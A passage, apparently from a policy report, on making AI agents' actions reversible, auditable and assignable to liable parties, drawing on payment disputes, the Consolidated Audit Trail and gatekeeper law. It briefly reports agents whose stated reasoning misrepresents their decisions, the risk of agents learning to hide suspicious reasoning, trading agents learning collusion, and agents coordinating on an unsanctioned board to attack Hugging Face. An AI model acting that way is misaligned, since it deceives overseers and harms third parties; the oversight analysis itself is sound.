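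The contract's rules kept the stolen ether in a holding account for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. On 20 July most of the computers that ran Ethereum switched to software that moved the ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. The old rules would not have allowed this one extra transfer, but the new software left the record of the theft and everyone else's payments unchanged.

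The investors got their ether back, but some users refused to switch because they believed nobody should be able to change the ledger after the fact. They continued the old version as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the stolen coins.

The reversal worked because the money was in one place and couldn't leave, and because most people running the network agreed to it. Such agreement is rare. In November 2017 a user accidentally locked more than 500,000 ether in faulty digital wallets, and the community declined to change the ledger again. A safeguard for everyday agent mistakes can't depend on persuading a whole network to install new software.

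### How far different actions can be undone

Reversal means undoing an action, or compensating for it so that the parties return to their original positions. The table gives typical cases, but the details vary by country and provider.

| Action | Who can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The customer's bank, often within about four months, if the claim meets the card network's rules | Dispute fees, and a shop that has already delivered |
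| Bank transfer | For some slower payments, the sender's bank, if it acts within days; for instant payments, usually only the recipient | Money that the recipient has already withdrawn |
| Stablecoin payment | The recipient; the issuer can often freeze the coins but may not return them | Coins that the recipient has already exchanged |
| Published message | The author or the site can delete it | Copies, and anything readers did because of it |
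| Deleted data | Whoever holds a backup | The loss of changes made since the backup |
| Disclosed secret | Nobody, though the owner can replace a password | Whatever others did with it; nobody can replace a medical history |
| Physical delivery | The recipient, by sending the goods back | Shipping costs, wear and spoiled food |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Its issuer can often freeze coins at a particular address. But if an agent pays a thief, the thief may sell the coins within five minutes, and the power to reverse the payment is then of little use.

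Someone other than the recipient can compensate the payer. Since October 2024, UK banks have usually had to refund customers, up to £85,000, when fraudsters trick them into sending a bank transfer. But this rule covers fraud, so if an agent paid an honest supplier ten times by mistake, its deployer would probably have to ask the supplier to return the extra money.

Reversal also becomes harder as agents build on each other's work. Say agent A pays B $100 for a report, B pays C $80 for data, and C pays D $60 for computing time. If A's bank takes back the $100, B has lost $80 unless C refunds it, and C then needs $60 from D. But D can't recover the computing time. Either one firm in the middle absorbs the loss or somebody has to reverse every transaction in the chain, including those that worked correctly.

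A deployer can sort an agent's permissions by how long each action stays reversible. An agent might be free to make card purchases from shops with good return policies, but need approval to send stablecoins or publish customer data. This is more informative than sorting by price, because an email that costs almost nothing to send can permanently reveal a secret.

### Disputes in agent payments

Several companies introduced payment systems for agents in 2025, but these mostly left disputes to the underlying payment method. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released that September, the shop remains the seller and handles returns and refunds. The agent can receive a payment token that works only at one shop and up to a set amount.

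Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, adds signed records called mandates. One type records what the user asked for, and another the basket of goods they approved. If the user isn't present, the agent can act within the limits in the first type of mandate. If the user complains, the bank and the shop can compare the purchase with the signed request.

These records help to show whether a customer authorised a purchase, but they don't settle every dispute. Suppose a customer signs a request for running shoes costing up to $120 without specifying a size, and the agent buys a $110 pair in the wrong size. The records would show that the agent stayed within its instructions, so a fraud claim would probably fail, and the customer would have to rely on the shop's return policy.

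The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets a website charge an agent a small amount before providing data or a service. Agents typically pay in stablecoins. No card network can take the money back, so a refund normally requires a new payment from the seller. This arrangement suits a purchase that costs a fraction of a cent, because investigating it would cost more than refunding it, but it is much riskier when a fault repeats the purchase thousands of times.

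These systems haven't settled how to resolve disputes or who is liable for wrong or fraudulent agent payments, which Breeden listed in June 2026 among the biggest issues for regulators and the industry. She also warned about AI firms and payment systems developing separate protocols. A refund that crosses two protocols could fail because the rules of each assign the decision to the other.

### Tools that make reversal possible

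A designer can make many actions easier to reverse. The simplest way is to delay settlement, so that a payment leaves the agent's control at once but reaches the seller later. If nobody objects in time, the payment goes through.

In escrow, a third party keeps the money until somebody shows that the seller has met a condition, such as delivering the goods. If nobody notices a fault, the money therefore isn't released automatically, as it would be after a simple delay. But like payment by smart contract, escrow works only if there is a reliable way to check the condition.

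For a task with several parts, an agent can reserve everything before committing to any of it. An agent booking a trip could ask an airline and a hotel to hold their offers for ten minutes, then confirm both or neither. Otherwise, it might buy a flight and then find that the hotel was full. Sellers may charge for holding an offer, because an agent could otherwise reserve rooms at ten hotels and release nine at the last moment.

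When an agent has to commit to one step at a time, its deployer can prepare a compensating action for each step. Database engineers call such a sequence a saga. If the third step fails, software reverses the second and then the first. The reversal is rarely perfect. Cancelling a $400 hotel booking might cost $50, and the only compensating action for an offensive email may be an apology.

Snapshots are useful for data. Before an agent reorganises a customer database, software saves a copy that the agent can't change or delete. Suppose the software saves the copy at noon, the agent damages the database at 12:30 and staff notice at 3:00. Restoring the copy repairs the damage but also removes every genuine order since noon, so the firm needs a separate log of those orders to enter them again.

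Insurance can pay for losses from actions that the other tools fail to reverse. If a fault costs $12,000 and has a 1% chance of happening each month, the expected loss is $120 a month, and the insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs. This works well when faults are unrelated. But if 10,000 customers use the same model and one update causes the fault in all their agents, the insurer faces claims of $120 million at once.

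### A 15-minute hold

Suppose an agent starts making 200 unnecessary payments of $5 each minute. After 12 minutes, its deployer finds the fault and stops it. The agent has made 2,400 payments and spent

200 × $5 × 12 = $12,000.

If the deployer had to dispute each payment separately to recover that money, and each dispute cost $15 to handle, the total would be $36,000, three times the amount at stake. A payment service could instead let the deployer dispute all the payments one agent made during a given period in a single claim.

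If the service holds every payment for 15 minutes, the first one is still three minutes from reaching its seller when the deployer finds the fault. The deployer can recover all $12,000 by cancelling the held payments within those three minutes, or by telling the service to extend the hold. In general,

money that has left = spending per minute × (minutes until cancellation − minutes of hold),

or zero if the hold is longer. As with a kill switch, the time spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do counts too.

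| Time until the deployer stops the agent and cancels | Gone with no hold | Gone with a 15-minute hold | Gone with a one-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 20 minutes | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 30 minutes | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| 2 hours | $120,000 | $105,000 | $60,000 |

A hold protects much less against a fault that nobody notices. If the agent runs all night, a 15-minute hold saves only the last $15,000. The deployer also needs a hard limit on total spending and an alarm that goes off well before the first payments go out.

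The hold may also shift the loss to the sellers. If they deliver data immediately and the deployer then cancels, they aren't paid for $12,000 worth of data. If they wait 15 minutes, every honest purchase takes 15 minutes longer. That might be fine for office supplies but not for an agent that needs a price quote within a second. A service could let sellers deliver small orders immediately, up to a daily limit, and hold the rest.

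Agents might learn to use the hold for profit too. An agent could order something for $5, then cancel if another seller offered it for $4.96. Sellers would raise their prices to cover this. With a cancellation fee of 2%, or ten cents on a $5 order, the agent would lose six cents by switching. A deployer recovering $12,000 spent by a runaway agent would pay a $240 fee.

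## Keeping records that allow an incident to be reconstructed

Before anyone can fairly reverse an agent's actions, they have to establish what the agent did and what led to it. After the crash of May 2010, US regulators took nearly five months to publish their findings. They had the futures records within weeks, but dozens of exchanges and brokers held the share records.

### Why the share records were hard to combine

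The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources of trading data. The SEC could ask brokers for their completed trades through a standard electronic form, but the replies left out orders, changes and cancellations. Such records don't show when a trader places large orders and cancels them, as Navinder Sarao did in futures.

Separate audit trails for shares and options did include orders. To combine them, investigators had to convert the records to one format, then match them using details they had in common. Suppose a broker logged sending order 517, for 300 shares, at 2:45:10, and an exchange logged receiving order X92, also for 300 shares, in the same second. If 20 brokers sent 300-share orders in that second, investigators couldn't tell which order became X92 unless the broker and the exchange had also recorded a shared order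 number.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to its page *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The exchanges didn't report it fully working until July 2024. CAT covers US shares and listed options but not futures, so even now it would lack the E-Mini trades that began the crash.

Each firm that handles an order gives it a number and reports what the firm did with it. When one firm passes an order to another, both generally report the handover. The central database uses the numbers to link these reports and gives the whole chain one identifier, so regulators can follow an order from the customer's request to the final trade or cancellation. Firms report by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators receive the corrected, linked records six days after the trade, which is soon enough for an investigation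 but too late for live monitoring.

The firms' clocks also have to agree. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, exchanges had to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official US time, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. A new SEC proposal would allow most business clocks 50 milliseconds, and clocks used only for manual orders a full second (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). With a 50-millisecond allowance, two firms' clocks could differ by a tenth of a second. At the worst point of the 2010 flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged nearly 200 E-Mini contracts in that time. Linked numbers would still show which order led to which trade, but not which of two unrelated trades that close together came first.

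A common format has proved difficult to achieve even with a central database. Firms still submit data in several formats, and SEC staff find that converting them makes the data harder to process and interpret.

### What the trail costs, and who should run it

In 2016 the SEC expected the consolidated audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, and the plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records. By 2024 the trail was receiving 154 trillion events a year, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Cuts have since brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. If the volume has stayed at its 2024 level, the 2026 budget works out to roughly a dollar per million events, not counting what firms spend on reporting.

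The industry has fought over who should pay for the trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement, and market participants have since gone back to court over the funding model. Another lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to require the trail.

Privacy is the other main dispute. The original plan called for customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. The SEC dropped these in stages, and in January 2026 it made the change permanent. Brokers now convert each customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code, which a separate secure system converts into a customer identifier. Regulators can follow one customer across several brokers without knowing the customer's name, and can ask a broker for it if they need it. The method works less well for foreign customers, who may use different identity documents at different brokers and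 so get several identifiers.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor it chose (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the change would probably not be complete until late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*).

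SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, had called for this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, defends a consolidated trail as essential to market oversight, though a FINRA company operates the database. The proposal would change who owns and pays for the trail but leave most of the reporting in place.

### A record for agents, field by field

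*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes standard logs of agents' prompts, tool requests and surroundings, so that investigators can trace harm back through a chain of agents. The table lists fields for these logs.

| Field | What to record | Nearest equivalent in share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Verified legal identity | Customer identifier |
| Agent and version | A number for each copy, and for the agent that created it | The algorithm behind each order, which European firms must know |
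| Model | Provider, exact version and settings | None |
| Instructions | Full text from the deployer and the user | An order's price, size and handling instructions |
| Inputs read | A copy of each message, page or file, with its source | Published prices |
| Tools called | Each request and its result, including failures | Orders sent and the exchange's replies |
| Delegated tasks | The task's number, its parent's number and the receiving agent | Linked order numbers |
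| Approvals | Who approved what, and what they saw | Approval to release a program, not each trade |
| Time | Start and end of each step | Time stamps |
| Memory | Everything the agent had stored when it decided | None |

A conventional trading program contains its own rules, so a firm that keeps the code has most of what it needs to reconstruct an incident. An AI agent also depends on a model that the provider may update or retire, so the record needs a separate field for the model.

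An agent's inputs are also harder to record than a trading program's. Trading programs react mainly to market prices, and the CAT gives regulators those prices, along with trading halts. An agent might act on a web page that changes an hour later, or an email that nobody else received. The log therefore needs a copy of what the agent read, not just the page's address.

Records can also omit negotiations. In January 2026 the SEC excused firms from reporting replies to requests for quotes if the replying firm must still confirm before a trade can happen. It decided that these replies weren't worth the cost of collecting, since any resulting trade would appear in the audit trail anyway. This reasoning is weaker for agents, because a non-binding message can still contain a false claim that another agent saves and acts on a week later.

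### Rerunning a decision

To rerun a learning agent's decision, investigators need the agent as it was when it made the decision, including its memory and its model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They can rebuild the memory as of any moment if the deployer saves a full copy once a week and logs every change in between.

Weights take more space. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so weekly copies would add up to about 7.3 terabytes a year. That is affordable, but most deployers rent their models and never have the weights. These deployers would need a contract that requires the provider to keep old versions available for as long as the deployers keep their logs.

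The rerun should use the recorded replies from tools and have no outside connection, or the agent could place the order again. The agent may also give a different answer each time, so one rerun is weak evidence. Suppose an agent bought a $9,000 machine after a supplier warned of a shortage. If it buys the machine in 80 of 100 reruns with the warning and in 15 of 100 without it, the warning probably led to the purchase.

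### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but Kohli cites work by Yan and colleagues showing that trading agents' stated reasoning doesn't reliably match how they reach their decisions. The agent above might write that it bought the machine because the price was low, even if reruns show that it buys at any price once it has read the warning.

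Changing one input at a time is a better test. When Wang and Saxena removed Barack Obama's name from a false tweet, for example, Gemini became far more likely to sell on it, so the name affected its decisions, whatever reasons the model gave. Examining a model's internal workings may eventually help too, but *Distributional AGI Safety* treats the reliability of such methods as an open problem.

The stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest what to test. For example, investigators might find a reference to a forged email they hadn't known about. But if deployers penalise agents for suspicious reasoning, the agents might learn to write more acceptable reasons without changing their behaviour.

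### Identifiers and logging duties

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes basing each agent's identifier on a public key. The agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the signer had the secret key, but not which model wrote the message. If 50 copies of an agent share a key, the signature also can't show which copy signed the message, so each copy needs its own key.

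The same proposal would make logs hard to alter without detection. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changed an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. A dishonest firm could still recalculate every later code, unless it had to send the latest code to an outsider regularly, such as every hour. The method also doesn't prevent a firm from writing a false entry to begin with.

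Chiodo and Müller propose registering systems and licensing those who develop or deploy them. Both measures would help investigators find the right firm, but the investigators would still need its logs.

The EU AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The listed uses don't include trading shares or shopping, so many agents in an agent economy would fall outside these duties. The Act also doesn't require different firms to use linked task numbers.

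Six months may be too short a time to keep records. Prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the 2010 flash crash. Operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) may now delete data after three years, which is also shorter than that delay.

### Tracing a duplicated order

In an invented example, a hotel's agent asks a buying service's agent for 200 towels. The buying service's agent orders them from a supplier's agent, but the hotel receives 400.

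| Time | Firm | Record | Parent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Hotel | A-71 | None | Requests 200 towels, with a manager's approval |
| 10:00:04 | Buying service | B-305 | A-71 | Orders 200 towels |
| 10:00:06 | Supplier | C-880 | B-305 | Accepts the order but doesn't confirm it yet |
| 10:00:34 | Buying service | B-306 | A-71 | Has had no reply for 30 seconds, so orders again |
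| 10:00:35 | Supplier | C-881 | B-306 | Accepts a second order |
| 10:00:36 | Supplier | C-880 | B-305 | Confirms the first order |

An investigator starts with the two deliveries, C-880 and C-881, and traces them back to B-305 and B-306, which both came from the hotel's single request, A-71. The buying service therefore created the duplicate when it retried. If it had reused the number B-305, the supplier's software could have detected the repeat and ignored it.

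Without the parent number of B-306, investigators could trace the second delivery back only as far as the buying service. The hotel's log contains only one request, but the buying service could reply that the log was incomplete.

If other fields were missing, investigators could still follow the chain but couldn't see the cause. For example, if the buying service hadn't recorded that it got no reply, they couldn't tell whether its agent had retried or had decided that 200 towels weren't enough.

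A wrong clock could even lead investigators to suspect the wrong mistake. If the supplier's clock were five seconds slow, its confirmation would be stamped 10:00:31, and the buying service would seem to have reordered after receiving it. Investigators could detect the error from the linked records, which would also show the supplier accepting the first order at 10:00:01, three seconds before the buying service sent it.

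### Joining records without exposing them

The more handovers a task passes through, the more likely it is that at least one is missing from the records. Suppose a task passes through ten handovers, and each firm records a handover correctly 90% of the time. If only the sender records each one, the record is complete in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. If the receiver records it too, and the two firms' errors are independent, a handover is lost only 1% of the time and the record is complete in about 90% of cases. A group of trading firms has urged the SEC to drop duplicate reports from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to save money. Duplicates seem worth paying for with agents, because their logs will probably be less reliable than brokers'.

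Full logs would also reveal sensitive information. If the hotel's instructions allow its agent to pay up to $9 a towel, a supplier who sees that limit has little reason to charge less. Customers' messages may contain medical or financial details.

Firms could keep the full records in-house and share only task numbers, times and a code calculated from each record. Others could later use the code to check that a firm hadn't changed the record. The calculation needs to include a secret random number, because otherwise a computer could quickly find an eight-digit bank account number by trying all 100 million possible values. Kohli's private totals reveal even less, but they can't show which order led to which.

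After an incident, an independent investigator could request the contents for only the affected tasks, much as regulators ask brokers for the name behind a CAT identifier. This is slower than searching one large database, but a large database is a bigger target. Randall reports that a lapse involving sensitive data at the SEC strengthened calls to remove small investors' identifiers from the CAT. Requesting contents from firms also fails if a firm has deleted its logs, so a marketplace should make keeping them a condition of membership.

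## Deciding who is liable

Records can show which firm did what, but somebody still has to decide which firm pays. US rules partly answer this for automated share trading by requiring the broker that connects a program to an exchange to control the program's orders, even if a client wrote the program.

### The Market Access Rule

A trader who isn't a member of a stock exchange has to reach it through a broker, whose identifier goes on every order. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast traders use that identifier to send orders to an exchange without going through the broker's systems. The industry called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. A broker might not know what a client's program was doing in the broker's name.

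The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which adopted the new rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A $10 million limit at the broker would stop it in less than two seconds.

Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their identifiers when Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, added a duty to prevent harm from that trading. They had to comply from July 2011. Their controls must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, look like mistakes or duplicates, or would break a trading rule. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must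 certify them.

These checks must run before an order reaches the exchange, and the broker must control them directly and exclusively, so it can't rely on a hedge fund's promise to check its own orders. A broker may hand over some controls to a client that is also a registered broker, but JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that SEC staff limit this to clients that are better placed to run the controls and aren't trading for themselves.

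The SEC can therefore penalise a broker for weak controls without proving that anyone intended harm. It did so with Knight Capital, even though the faulty program was Knight's own and not a customer's. The controls have to be "reasonably designed", so one bad order doesn't automatically put a broker in breach. The rule also doesn't require the broker to compensate other traders who lost money.

The SEC's Market Access Rule 15c3-5 doesn't exempt AI agents' orders, but it gives the agents' owners limited protection. It applies to access to exchanges and similar trading systems, and market makers fill many orders from small investors themselves, without sending them to an exchange. The controls the rule requires also don't assess whether an investment is sensible, so an agent's order to put a customer's entire $1,700 into a worthless company would probably pass every check.

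### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability

The Market Access Rule is an example of gatekeeper liability, which makes a firm legally responsible for harm that it could have blocked by refusing someone access. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should do this to a firm that neither committed the misconduct nor was its main beneficiary. He sets out four conditions:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoers can't deter serious misconduct well enough.
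2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather use someone else.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Brokers meet the third condition unusually well. A trader can't reach an exchange without one, and every broker has to follow the same rule, so traders gain little by switching to a more lenient one. The fourth condition also holds, because software can compare an order with a limit in a fraction of a second.

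In an agent economy, the first condition depends mostly on the deployer. Suppose a small firm with $50,000 runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the firm can't lose more than its $50,000, so its own expected loss is $500. The threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend $5,000 on better limits. An anonymous deployer has even less reason. Where deployers are easy to find and can pay, the case for making someone else liable is much weaker.

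The other three conditions vary from one access provider to another.

| Candidate | Reason of its own to act | Power to stop the harm | Cost of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker or marketplace | Moderate; cheated customers leave, but each order earns a fee | High for orders on its own system | Low for size, speed and duplicates; high for hidden flaws |
| Payment network | Strong for fraud it has to refund; weak for authorised mistakes | High for payments; none for unpaid work | Low for unusual amounts; high for judging whether the buyer wanted the goods |
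| Model provider | Moderate; its reputation suffers, but strangers harmed by an agent aren't its customers | Moderate; deployers can switch models or run one privately | Low for testing its own updates; high for checking every customer's task |
| Cloud host | Weak | Moderate; deployers can move to another host | Very high, because it rarely knows what a program is for |

Brokers and marketplaces are the best candidates for liability, at least for orders that are too large, too fast or repeated. Marketplaces' own incentives haven't always been enough to keep harmful products out. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found thousands of banned, unsafe or mislabelled products on Amazon. In *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, Martin (2021) explains that Amazon had routinely avoided strict liability for other sellers' defective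 goods by arranging its business so that it didn't count as the seller or distributor. He argues that courts and scholars focus too much on those definitions. Treating Amazon as a gatekeeper would shift attention to the harm it could have prevented.

A payment network is well placed to enforce a customer's spending limit, but not to judge whether an agent bought the right thing. UK banks already have a similar responsibility, because the sending and receiving firms usually each pay half the cost of refunding a defrauded customer. This gives the receiving firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

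If a deployer uses a sound model to run a scam, the model provider is at most a gatekeeper, and detecting the scam might require reading millions of customers' private work. But a provider that releases a faulty update has helped cause the resulting harm, so its liability should depend on the update and how the provider tested it. Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability hardly matter in that case.

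Cloud hosts meet the conditions least well. It would make more sense to require them to cut off a program promptly after a valid order from a regulator than to make them pay for harm they had little chance of noticing.

### Objections to gatekeeper liability

A gatekeeper that is liable for agents' mistakes may block far too many transactions. Suppose a payment firm earns 50 cents on a $50 order and has to refund the full $50 if the order turns out to be an agent's mistake. The firm loses money on average once the chance of a mistake passes 1%. But if a correct order leaves the buyer and seller $10 better off between them, and a mistaken one wastes $50, the order is worth allowing until the chance of a mistake reaches about 17%. The firm would therefore refuse orders with a chance of a mistake between 1% and 17%, even though they were worth making.

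It could charge more for risky orders instead. An order with a 5% chance of being a mistake would need a fee of $2.50, which still leaves most of the $10 gain. This works only if the firm can estimate the risk. Another solution is to make the gatekeeper liable only when it fails to run required checks, much as the Market Access Rule does. The gatekeeper would then not pay for mistakes that pass those checks, so the deployer would still need to be liable.

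Gatekeepers may also avoid learning about problems if the law punishes them only for what they knew. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal that would lower the threshold for action and have gatekeepers pass information to a regulator. An agent marketplace could report suspicious patterns before it had enough evidence to expel anyone. But if it faced penalties only for reporting too little, it would probably report almost everything.

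Small users could lose access. If a marketplace spends $200 checking each new agent, it has little reason to accept a customer who brings in $50 a year. Prepaid accounts reduce this problem. Robinhood's agent accounts already work this way, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). A marketplace could accept almost anyone with a prepaid account, because the possible loss is small and the deposit covers it. Prepayment doesn't work for harm that costs more than the deposit, such as a leaked medical record.

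Compliance costs also favour large gatekeepers. A system that costs $5 million a year adds five cents to each order for a firm with 100 million orders, but $5 for a firm with one million. The largest firms could then decide who may use an agent. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo sees value in having private firms help regulators with limited resources, but warns that a badly designed system gives those firms broad authority with no accountability. Smaller marketplaces could share a checking service, and gatekeepers could be required to give reasons for a refusal and allow an outside appeal. Appeals take time, though, so they are less useful to a business that needs to place an order today.

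### Why intent is a poor test for software

Even with good gatekeepers, the deployer is usually the first party to look to for compensation, because it chose to use the agent and gave the agent authority. An agent has no money of its own, so the victim bears the loss unless another person or firm has to pay.

Some laws against market manipulation depend on intent. US law prohibits spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing with a program. His programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for, so prosecutors could connect the program's behaviour to Coscia's intent.

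Evidence of intent may not exist for a learning agent. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied simulated trading programs that learned to limit competition without anyone telling them to. A deployer of such a program could honestly say that it had only asked for higher profits. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the judges looked at what the programmer knew, but a programmer's knowledge is much less informative when nobody wrote the rule that caused the trade.

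A regulator could prohibit a pattern instead, such as repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders on one side of the market while trading on the other. Honest market makers also cancel many orders as prices change, so the rule would need careful thresholds.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes imposing legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, because courts generally can't decide whether an action was legal if the actor has no legal status. These duties might give developers a clearer standard for training agents to obey the law. They wouldn't by themselves compensate anyone, because the agent still couldn't pay.

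Courts and legislators have already rejected the argument that an AI, rather than the people who build or use it, is responsible for what it does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred developers and users of AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

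### Strict liability or negligence

Under negligence, a deployer pays for the harm its agent causes only if the deployer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

A deployer is considering an update that would earn it $2,500. Without testing, the update has a 10% chance of causing $40,000 of harm to strangers, for an expected loss of $4,000. A $2,000 test would reduce the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $800. The test prevents $3,200 of expected harm, so a court would probably find skipping it unreasonable. The deployer has good reason to run the test under either rule.

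The two rules lead to different decisions once the test is done. Under negligence, the careful deployer expects to earn $2,500 − $2,000 = $500 and releases the update, while strangers bear the remaining $800 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the deployer expects to lose $300 and doesn't release it. If nobody else benefits from the update, not releasing it is the better decision, because the update would do more harm than good.

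Strict liability also makes claims easier to prove. A victim has to show that the agent caused the loss, but not which test the deployer should have run. That matters when the deployer has all the records and can't fully explain the model's decision.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation, which it can do when developers receive too little of the benefit from their systems. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause, so they can still profit if their systems do more good than harm. But if an update is worth $5,000 to its users and earns the developer only $600 after testing, $800 of expected liability would stop a useful release unless the developer could raise its price.

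Negligence also gives the victim a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, a seller certain of compensation might ship 50 identical orders without asking why, although courts can discourage this by reducing the payment to careless victims. Negligence also spares a small deployer that did everything right and could not have found the fault in a rented model. But it needs an accepted standard of care, and the standard for AI agents is still developing. Lawfare argues that the prospect of damages or a costly settlement can push developers towards better safety practices even before Congress creates a full regulatory system.

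Legislators could also reward good practices with immunity from liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes proposals that give companies this immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. This could encourage companies to be open about their practices, but the victim may get nothing when an audited agent fails.

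Strict liability seems better suited to cases where an agent harms strangers, who didn't choose the deployer and can't inspect its tests. A deployer and its business customers can divide the risk differently by contract. Neither arrangement helps much if the deployer can't pay, so deployers of agents that could do serious damage should also have to carry insurance or post a deposit.

### Harm from many agents that each behave acceptably

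Liability usually requires showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant. This can be impossible to show when many agents contribute. Suppose a booking service can handle 100,000 requests a minute, and 1,200 deployers' agents each send 100. The total of 120,000 brings the service down and causes $1.2 million of losses. Removing any one deployer's agent would still leave 119,900 requests, enough to bring the service down, so this requirement is not met for any of the deployers.

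A court could divide the loss by contribution, so that each deployer pays $1,000. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) offers a precedent. The Supreme Court of California let a woman sue makers of a harmful drug although she couldn't identify whose product had injured her, and each maker's share of the damages depended on its market share. But suing 1,200 deployers for $1,000 each could easily cost more than it recovered.

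Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full $1.2 million from any one deployer, which could then pursue the others for their shares. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would allow this across developers, distributors and deployers, and would base each party's final share on its contribution to the harm. Joint and several liability makes recovery easier for the victim, but a deployer responsible for a tiny part of the harm might have to cover the shares of parties that had vanished or gone bankrupt.

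Feedback makes each seller's contribution harder to define. With a loop gain of 0.9, a first sale of $1,000 leads to total sales of $10,000. If every seller were liable for its own sale and all the sales that followed from it, the charges would add up to $100,000, ten times the actual sales. But sellers liable only for their own sales would not have to consider the reactions they set off.

The number of agents matters less for deciding liability than the number of parties deploying them. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and about 700 carried out the attack. OpenAI was running them all, so nobody has to divide responsibility among hundreds of firms.

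When many deployers each behave acceptably but together cause harm, the operator of the shared service is often better placed to prevent it. In the booking example, the operator could cap total requests at 100,000 or charge more as traffic approached that level. It would be reasonable to hold the operator liable if it had no such control, and a deployer liable if its agent evaded the limit. Where there is no operator, a compensation fund financed by a small fee on each deployer may be more practical than thousands of lawsuits, though a fee that ignores how each agent behaves does little to prevent harm.

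### Law in force

Most existing law predates AI agents. In nearly every US state, electronic transactions law allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviews it. Negligence, contract and product liability law apply too, although courts are still working out how. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a court allowed a product liability claim against the developer of a Character.AI chatbot to proceed. It also explains that a product that learns may be safe at launch and become harmful later, which makes it harder to say that the original design was defective.

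Congress has passed little on the subject. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault introduced by an update under its control.

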